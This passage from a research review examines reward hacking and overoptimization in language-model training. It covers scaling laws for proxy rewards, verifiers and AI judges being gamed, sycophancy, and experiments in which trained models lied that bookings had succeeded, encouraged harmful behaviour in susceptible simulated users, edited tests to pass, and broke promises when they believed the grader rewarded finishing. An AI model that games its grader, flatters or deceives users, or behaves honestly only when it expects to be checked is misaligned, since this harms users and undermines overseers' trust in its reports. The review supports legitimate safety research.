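Suppose that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25 in a best-of-*n* experiment. The gold score then peaks at *d* = 2, which takes about 147 samples:

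| Samples | Distance *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

A developer who overshot the peak by a factor of seven would lose 5% of the gain, and would lose all of it only at 24 million samples.

The decline is gradual whatever the values of *a* and *b*. If *x* is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, the gain as a share of its highest value is *x*(2 − *x*) for best-of-*n* and *x*(1 − ln *x*) for reinforcement learning. Going 50% past the peak distance therefore loses 25% of the highest gain with best-of-*n* and 11% with reinforcement learning. Neither formula can produce a sudden drop, so a sudden failure would have fit them poorly.

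A decline that is gradual over *d* can still be sudden in training time. If a policy switches entirely to an answer it used to give once in a million times, *d* rises from 0 to about 3.7. Even if the switch took only 20 steps, a plot against *d* would spread the change over a wide range. But in Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to training time and the decline was gradual by either measure.

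The reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula fitted these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. The rise and fall in win rate therefore doesn't depend on a separate reward model to exploit.

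### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and after more optimization. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for every proxy size, while *b* shrank steadily as proxies grew. More training data also helped. Proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all of them improved beyond that point. This is a threshold in the grader's ability, and crossing it makes training safer.

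Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the amount of data matters. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of ln *M*. If it is exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the highest gain by only about 40%.

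Aouad and colleagues explain their result by comparing optimization against a proxy to picking the best item from a random sample. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of *N* answers is about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above average, and *M* comparisons can provide information about at most 2*M* answers. The KL divergence a policy can safely reach should therefore grow with ln *M*, or by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data. This pattern held when a third of the labels were wrong at random. However, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning.

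In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it had the same effect as ending training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Replacing the reward model during training should help more. The formula predicts that splitting training into *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, adds *bd* ln *k* to the gain, provided that *a* and *b* stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to *d*. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, a single run to a distance of 4 gains 1.2 points, slightly less than its peak, while four rounds of distance 1 gain 4 points in total.

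Recent evidence supports the idea behind this calculation. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to how other language models are built, using a second model's prediction of how well each proposal would work as the reward. When this grader had only a fixed set of past experiments, its ranking of new proposals eventually became worse than random. It stayed largely accurate when the researchers regularly tested some of the highest-rated proposals and gave it the results. New comparisons by the same raters won't remove a blind spot they share in the way that an experiment can correct a mistaken prediction.

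The policy's size made little difference to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also similar. On this evidence, a more capable policy doesn't exploit its grader more. But two sizes a factor of five apart are too narrow a range to rule out phase transitions like those that Pan and colleagues found.

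### Why the true score falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Among answers with a given score, the average true quality is then a fixed share of the score:

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any rise in the score is real and the other half is luck, but the true score never falls.

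Gao and colleagues think it falls because optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so even when answers are far too long. This would also explain why larger proxies have a smaller *b*, since they probably remain reliable on a wider range of answers.

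#### Rare but enormous errors

The size of the largest errors also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and distinguish light-tailed from heavy-tailed errors. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of an error falls at least exponentially as its size grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, so enormous errors are unusual but not negligible.

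Suppose that a scoring error adds 100 points to one answer in a million, and 10,000 points to one in a trillion. A policy can raise its average score by a point if it gives the 100-point answer 1% of the time, which takes a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.08. Giving the 10,000-point answer once in 10,000 times raises the average by the same amount, at a divergence of only 0.002. If this pattern continues without limit, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model, even if its work is no better. Kwa and colleagues prove this for heavy-tailed errors in general. It doesn't hold for light-tailed errors. If the chance of an error of *x* points is e<sup>−*x*</sup>, for example, raising the average by a point takes a divergence of about 1 with either answer.

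They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty can raise quality as far as one likes. This is reassuring, but it depends on the errors being unrelated to quality. If a reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers, strong selection for high scores will mostly pick mediocre answers with large errors.

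Two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed. They searched for high-scoring strings of text, but the best ones were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 for a gain of only about 0.02 points. They infer that the gold score falls in the Gao team's experiments because the proxy's errors are related to quality, so the features that produce large errors also make answers worse.

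Heavy-tailed errors could produce a failure with little warning, because the KL divergence would stay small throughout. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training may not find them, since an answer with a probability of one in a trillion is very hard to find by trial and error. The problem can't occur if grades have an upper limit, as they do in most tests and rubrics and for the bank's reviewers, who can't give more than ten points. Not every reward has such a limit. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading agent rewarded by profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed, and capping its reward would teach it to ignore very large losses.

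### Blind spots that a gold model can't reveal

The gold model can't have a blind spot in these experiments, because its scores define what is good. If it had learned from its human raters to prefer code without locks, missing locks would count as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Their curves therefore show how a policy exploits a small network's errors in copying a larger one, and are not direct evidence about the errors people make.

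The averages also hide abrupt changes on individual prompts. One prompt asked, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curve is an average of many such jumps, and it would stay smooth only if they happened at different sample counts on different prompts.

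Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They write that such manipulation may come with "phase changes that break the trends seen in this paper". Their curves are good evidence that exploiting a reward model's errors can be gradual, but they don't test premise 5, because the experiment didn't depend on the policy predicting its grader.

### Training on written criteria with weak and strong judges

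More recent experiments use graders closer to current practice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies models trained to answer medical and scientific questions, with an AI judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three frontier models that were not used in training graded the same answers independently.

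With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the weak judge had just begun to count as met. On medical questions, all three panel members rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

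This was a steady increase in familiar errors rather than a switch to a new strategy. The weak judge gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required statement, or covered the right topic without making the right point. The proportions of these errors hardly changed during training. Policy size also made little difference. With the weak judge, models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39% and ended about 25 points higher. These results are evidence against a size threshold within that range, although even the largest model is small by late-2026 standards.

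The training score was at or near its highest at the end of every run, so it couldn't be used to detect the failure. The researchers found a warning sign that doesn't require a better judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the criteria, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the criteria. This difference shrank while the model was really learning to meet the criteria, and it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

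A model's score may keep rising while its answers get worse. Gupta and Joshi report that on 78.4% of prompts, judges who compared answers without using the criteria preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong judge. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The strong judge applied the criteria fairly well, but the criteria left out much of what makes an answer good.

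### Checking every attempt exactly

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task where a program can calculate the true score, so they didn't need to rely on a panel. A model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each decision depended on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features had only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program could work out exactly which features mattered. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against verifiers with different flaws, while the program scored every attempt in the background.

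The model's true score was 0.73 at the start and averaged 0.87 after training with the exact verifier. The flawed verifiers produced four patterns:

- **Padding.** One verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to explain the decision but ignored irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite seven or eight features where about three mattered. In one run, the verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67.
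- **Saturation.** Another verifier checked only whether the model stated the right decision. Nearly every answer passed at once, so 137 of the 150 steps taught the model nothing, and its true score drifted down to 0.71.
- **Dilution.** Random mistakes about which features an answer cited weakened learning. With an error rate of 5% per feature, the true score still reached 0.82, but with 30% it ended at 0.64.
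- **No clear harm.** A verifier with an outdated rule book gave many wrong scores but usually ranked answers correctly. Its models reached 0.84 and 0.88.

The researchers could largely predict these patterns by testing each verifier on prepared answers before training. The measurements that mattered most were how often the verifier preferred the worse of two answers and whether it tended to overrate or underrate them. For the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrated answers did 2.3 times as much damage. Overrating can reward a bad habit, while underrating mostly leaves good attempts unrewarded.

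When the team repeated the work with other software and a second model, the padding verifier again did harm in all ten runs, though in three of them the harm was within the margin of error. The harm was also much smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 points compared with about 0.22 originally, and the researchers couldn't find out why. The second model, Phi-3.5-mini, was barely harmed when it started training with a true score of 0.67. After more preliminary training had raised its starting score to 0.76, the same verifier did 0.09 points of harm. A model may therefore need some competence at a task before it can exploit the grader, but two starting points aren't enough to tell whether the effect appears suddenly.

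### Which conditions produce which shape

Gupta and Joshi sort the results of training with faulty verifiers by their shape. The main ones are as follows, with examples from the studies they cover:

| Shape | True performance | Typical conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graceful decline | Improves more slowly or ends slightly lower | Random errors, with a verifier that is still right more often than wrong | With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, a model reached 72% on a mathematics test instead of 76% |
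| Plateau | Stops improving while the training score rises | An exploit that is compatible with doing much of the task | A verifier that accepted any answer with "Certainly" held accuracy at 64%, compared with 86% normally |
| Divergence | Falls while the training score rises | An AI judge that the model gradually learns to fool | The training score separated from the true score near step 450 |
| Collapse | Falls close to zero | An exploit that is easy to produce, works on nearly every task and replaces the work | A verifier that accepted any answer with "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6% |
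| Rebound | Drops after early attempts at hacking have failed and become rarer | A model that can alter its own tests, especially when honest work earns little | A model ended up hacking 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of problems |

One shape can follow another. In one study, a model trained against a judge of reasoning steps first diverged and then collapsed, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%.

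Some of these failures were much faster than the decline in Gao's curves. By about step 50, Egashira and colleagues' near-miss verifier was passing almost every wrong answer. In another experiment, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its AI judge marked correct. In a third, models converged on empty answers within about 170 steps. These failures were probably fast because each exploit worked on many tasks, and training amplifies errors that many tasks share. Gao's proxies made different errors on different prompts, so the policy's mistakes accumulated gradually.

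An exploit also has to work often enough for a model to learn it. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments did not learn to exploit a trigger phrase that the verifier accepted only half the time. This fits the break-even calculation for the bank's missing locks. If predicting the rater better made an exploit more reliable, it could push the exploit past the break-even point. But these experiments varied the verifier's reliability, not the model's ability to predict it.

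The same verifier errors can cause different patterns of failure in different models. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still learned well with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. This makes it risky to generalize from the available studies. Of the 46 in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also largely excluded reward models trained on human preferences, so their classification is of little help in predicting the shape of the failure when people make the errors.

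## Experiments with people as the raters

To test the threshold argument on human error, researchers need people who can be misled and a way to tell when they have been. The first such studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now far behind the best. Some measured real people's judgements, and others had AI models play the users. A partial replication has since failed to reproduce the best-known result.

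### What people's preferences reward

If people like to hear that they are right, training on their choices will reward agreement even when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted people's choices from these labels with 71% accuracy, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data.

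Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, but no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

Training can turn a small preference into a large effect. If people choose one kind of answer 56% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores it about 0.24 points higher. With β at 0.05, the exact solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of such answers by about 124. If the preferred answers are those that agree with users' mistakes, a model that agreed 10% of the time before training would agree 93% of the time afterward. This assumes the answers are otherwise equally good. When agreeing means saying something false, people's preference for truthful answers would offset some or all of the advantage.

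Sharma and colleagues also tested this conflict with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd-workers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. On the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. The false answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model.

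During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to what users liked and to repeat their mistakes. But when the researchers used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became rarer. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the reward model wasn't the only cause.

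Because agreeing with users is a fault only when they are wrong, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to assess whether each user's claim was justified. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

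The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made unjustified claims about morality or relationships, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. People make the regular errors that premise 1 requires, but the size and even the direction of these errors depend on who is rating and what they are asked.

### Making wrong answers more convincing

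In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

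These people did not supply the training score. For the stories, it came from a reward model trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on general chat preferences. For the programs, it came from the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but people approved of more answers. They also accepted more wrong ones, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

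| Task and source of the training score | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The story model learned to invent more plausible quotations and to argue consistently for one option. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose and the acceptance of wrong answers increased much less.

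#### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the story experiments. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training software cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

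Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switching to a newer Llama model that could read them. They tested only the version with general chat preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%, the level of guessing. With the newer model and shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the score rose. They did not repeat the tests with people, so the improved model's remaining mistakes may still have become more convincing.

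In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, Wen and colleagues wrote that many developers have to shorten long inputs, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long text. This is a reasonable experiment, but the original paper had presented its set-up as standard practice without mentioning either restriction. Its story results mostly show what training does when correct answers get no more reward than wrong ones, which gives a model little incentive to do honest work, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments.

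The programming result is stronger evidence. The software cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, though they did not rerun the training.

The programming model didn't need to represent any individual rater. During reinforcement learning, it received only the results of two simple tests per problem, and code that handles just the simple cases will pass most simple tests, whoever writes them. The study also couldn't have detected a threshold, because it compared each model only before and after training.

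### Targeting susceptible users

Paid raters usually judge answers to somebody else's question, so the model gets no information about the individual rater, whereas users who rate their own conversations reveal much more about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would teach a model to use this information. They had AI models play the users and predict how satisfied each would be. Over several rounds, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

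At first, all the simulated users rewarded some kind of bad behaviour. In one task, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket, but users couldn't see the failure. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. All the users had the same blind spot, so the model could exploit it without having to tell them apart.

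The researchers then made only some users susceptible, in a task where people discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Susceptible users' backgrounds suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, while other users seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the backgrounds did not say the susceptible users were gullible.

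Targeting benefits the model because most users would rate the same answer poorly. If a harmful answer gains as much with a susceptible user as it loses with anyone else, the earlier calculation for rater errors applies. To gain overall, the model must give such answers to the susceptible 2% more than 49 times as often as to the others. That ratio is hard to reach, but the backgrounds made the two groups easy to distinguish.

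Llama could presumably understand these backgrounds before training, and training then taught it to act on them. This supports the direction claim and shows that a model may exploit knowledge it already had about its raters. But Williams and colleagues varied the share of susceptible users rather than the model's ability to recognize them, so they could not have found the threshold in premise 5. They also simulated the users and deliberately made some of them reward harmful answers.

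#### What the safeguards did

Mixing ordinary safety training into each round did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead developers. Those tests were also poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity.

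Another safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

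### When the model can't tell users apart

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when users' wishes are hidden. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to talk with simulated users about personal problems, and based the reward on how each user felt at the end. In the usual set of profiles, about a quarter of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They varied this share from zero to 50%.

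They tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were to blame in a dispute. The forum had judged half of these people to be at fault. Before training, the model sided with 34% of the people at fault. That figure hardly changed after training without validation-seekers, but it rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in validation-seekers' share of the mix.

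The trained models distinguished people at fault from the others as well as before, but sided with both groups more often. Asking for honesty made little difference. The rate at which the models sided with people at fault rose by 11 points for those who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't ask. The models had therefore learned to please an average user and applied this to everyone.

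By contrast, when users' goals were stated during training, the model sided with at least 96% of people who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with people at fault who had other goals. Training produced misleading answers with or without information about individual users, but that information changed who received them.

The change looks gradual. After 30 training steps with validation-seekers at 50%, the model was already siding with 40–42% of people who were at fault. With validation-seekers at about 25%, the increase did not appear until step 60 or 100, depending on the run. Zhang and colleagues tested the models only at steps 30, 60 and 100, so they could have missed a jump in between.

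Their comparison of hidden and stated goals comes closest to testing premise 5. When goals were hidden, a user's first message identified them only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Stating the goals removed this uncertainty, and the model switched from pleasing everyone to targeting each type of user. To find out whether the switch is sudden as accuracy rises, researchers could use messages that reveal the goal 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Accuracy may not be the only factor, because in one run the model did not learn to target users when an arbitrary label identified their type without explaining what they wanted.

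### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is the best-documented case involving real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

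The update did well in the usual tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive response from test users than to the expert testers' sense that something was off.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI spent the following two days monitoring usage, user feedback and other signals, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

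For users, the change was sudden because they received a finished update. OpenAI's account includes no measurements taken during training, so readers can't tell from it whether sycophancy had grown gradually. It also includes no evidence that GPT-4o had become better at predicting people. Flattery pleases many users, so it didn't require much information about any one of them. OpenAI found that stored memories of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they increased it broadly.

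Reweighting the reward can produce an abrupt change by itself. Suppose flattery costs one point on the main signal and gains two on users' ratings, and that these ratings make up a share *w* of the total score. Flattery then changes the score by

$$2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$$

Flattering users earns the model more reward than not flattering them once *w* passes one third. With β at 0.05, a model that originally flattered users in 10% of its answers would flatter them in 1.5% if *w* were 30%, and in 86% if *w* were 40%. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest change to *w* by developers could greatly increase flattery while the model's understanding of its users stays the same.

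OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block releases over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good. It did not conclude that users' ratings were useless, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. More recent evidence supports both the concern and the continued use of feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users tended to give favourable ratings to real conversations with Claude that were potentially disempowering. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

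In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise answers that real users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. When only the revision informed by the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. These figures are approximate, because the automatic check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations. Developers who let an AI judge overrule users may discard some of the corrections that only users can provide.

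## Whether models track the grader more as training goes on

A model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so we can't tell from high scores which goal a model has. The difference appears only when the grader's standards change, as with the bank's specialist in timing flaws.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some mention graders there. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their grader and measured whether the models behaved differently. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

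### Planting a belief about the grader

The simplest way to change a model's belief about what the grader prefers would be to state the preference in the prompt. When the researchers did this, models sometimes recognized that they were being tested. One model decided to follow the user's preference over the grader's, which looked like loyalty to the user, but it did so because it thought graders would reward that choice.

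The researchers instead trained models on invented blog posts, memos and manuals from a world in which the belief was true. In one set of about 4,600 documents, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python. In another set of the same size, OpenAI's leadership prefers loops, which do the same job over several lines. The researchers trained one copy of the model on both sets and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models respond to these preferences, so the copies couldn't imitate behaviour they had read about.

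Both copies then wrote code. If *R* is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\text{gap} = R_{\text{grader wants comprehensions}} - R_{\text{grader wants loops}}$$

In each case, the other party wants the opposite of what the grader wants. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means the other party has more influence.

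The tests need a second party because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early tests with only one party, a model that researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, so it used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that follows the grader's preference might be trying to please users if it assumes that they want the same thing. Teaching the model that users want the opposite prevents it from assuming this.

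To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the party each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, as the original model had. A gap in the grader's favour is therefore more informative when researchers can compare it with the gap for an earlier version of the same model.

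### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They came from reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law on coding style. They tested each pair on three style choices and in both directions, which required training 36 copies of each checkpoint.

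The researchers tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these also involved a moral conflict, such as whether to falsify a report, but this comparison covers only the style of the code. There is a nearly 100% probability that the grader's average advantage over each of the other three parties was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first. The three comparisons without the grader changed much less, although the gap between users and EU law probably grew too (98%).

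The increase was clear on the short Python tasks but less certain on ordinary programming exercises, where its probability was 60–81%, depending on which party the grader was compared with. On tasks with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users more likely shrank than grew.

#### A promise to a supervisor

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also planted beliefs about honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each then had to complete a programming task that required a file-editing tool, but its supervisor would grant the necessary rights only if it promised never to use that tool. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise:

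| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise roughly doubled when it believed that the grader rewards finishing the task rather than honesty. The late checkpoint's odds rose by a factor of about 68. In a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

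The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't cause its dishonesty. Its behavior changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, and it then kept its promise more often than the early checkpoint did. A model like this would seem trustworthy wherever it expected someone to check its honesty.

### Other explanations for the growing gap

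Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain a change from 16 to 78 points. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the results differed by at most six points, although the repetitions shared more than 80% of their documents.

Better recall is a more serious possibility. The late checkpoint mentioned the planted preferences more often in its reasoning. Among the answers with the longest reasoning on the ten added sets of tasks, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%. Suppose a model always favors the grader over users, but recalls their preferences in one answer in ten early in training and in half of its answers later. The gap between the grader and users would grow about fivefold even if the model favored the grader no more strongly than before. If it favored users and the leadership equally, the gap between those two would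 stay near zero throughout, so the comparisons without a grader can't rule out better recall.

Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled a preference. The grader's advantage over each other party still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% in each comparison. But this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added sets of tasks, and none on several, so the evidence is weaker than the probability suggests. Longer reasoning didn't explain the increase. The researchers haven't tested whether a model that gets better at programming simply associates code more closely with graders than with users. They suggest testing this by comparing the grader with Python's official style guide.

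When asked directly, every checkpoint could name the grader's preference almost without error, so they knew about the same amount about the grader but differed in how much they acted on it. According to Premise 5, behaviour changes when the model's predictions about its rater become accurate. In this experiment the researchers supplied the prediction, and further training still made the models act on it more. Khursheed and colleagues' gpt-oss-20b likewise began to act on a grader's stated preference only when training rewarded this.

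### A slope or a step

The average gap tends to rise across the four checkpoints, which looks more like a gradual change than a sudden one, but four checkpoints are too few to tell. If they were evenly spaced, a switch that took 1% of the period between the first and the last would probably fall between two neighbouring checkpoints, and a graph would spread it over a third of that period. The honesty tests compared only two checkpoints, so they can't distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one.

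Averaging could also hide sudden changes. Each pair of parties has 42 gaps, one for each combination of the 14 sets of tasks and three style choices. If each gap jumped at a different time, the average would still rise smoothly, as it does when the bank's model finds the reviewers' blind spots one by one. The early checkpoint's 16-point gap shows that the model was already somewhat sensitive to the grader's preferences, which is mild evidence against a switch from ignoring the grader to following it.

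Testing at more closely spaced checkpoints would be feasible. The promise experiment needs only two trained copies per checkpoint, so 20 checkpoints would take 40 copies, barely more than the researchers trained for a single checkpoint in the style experiment. The results would still cover only one training run of one model.

### After training on reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, where the models learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap for list comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that had learned to edit the tests. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Kimi's smaller increase is hard to interpret because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to another developer's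 model.

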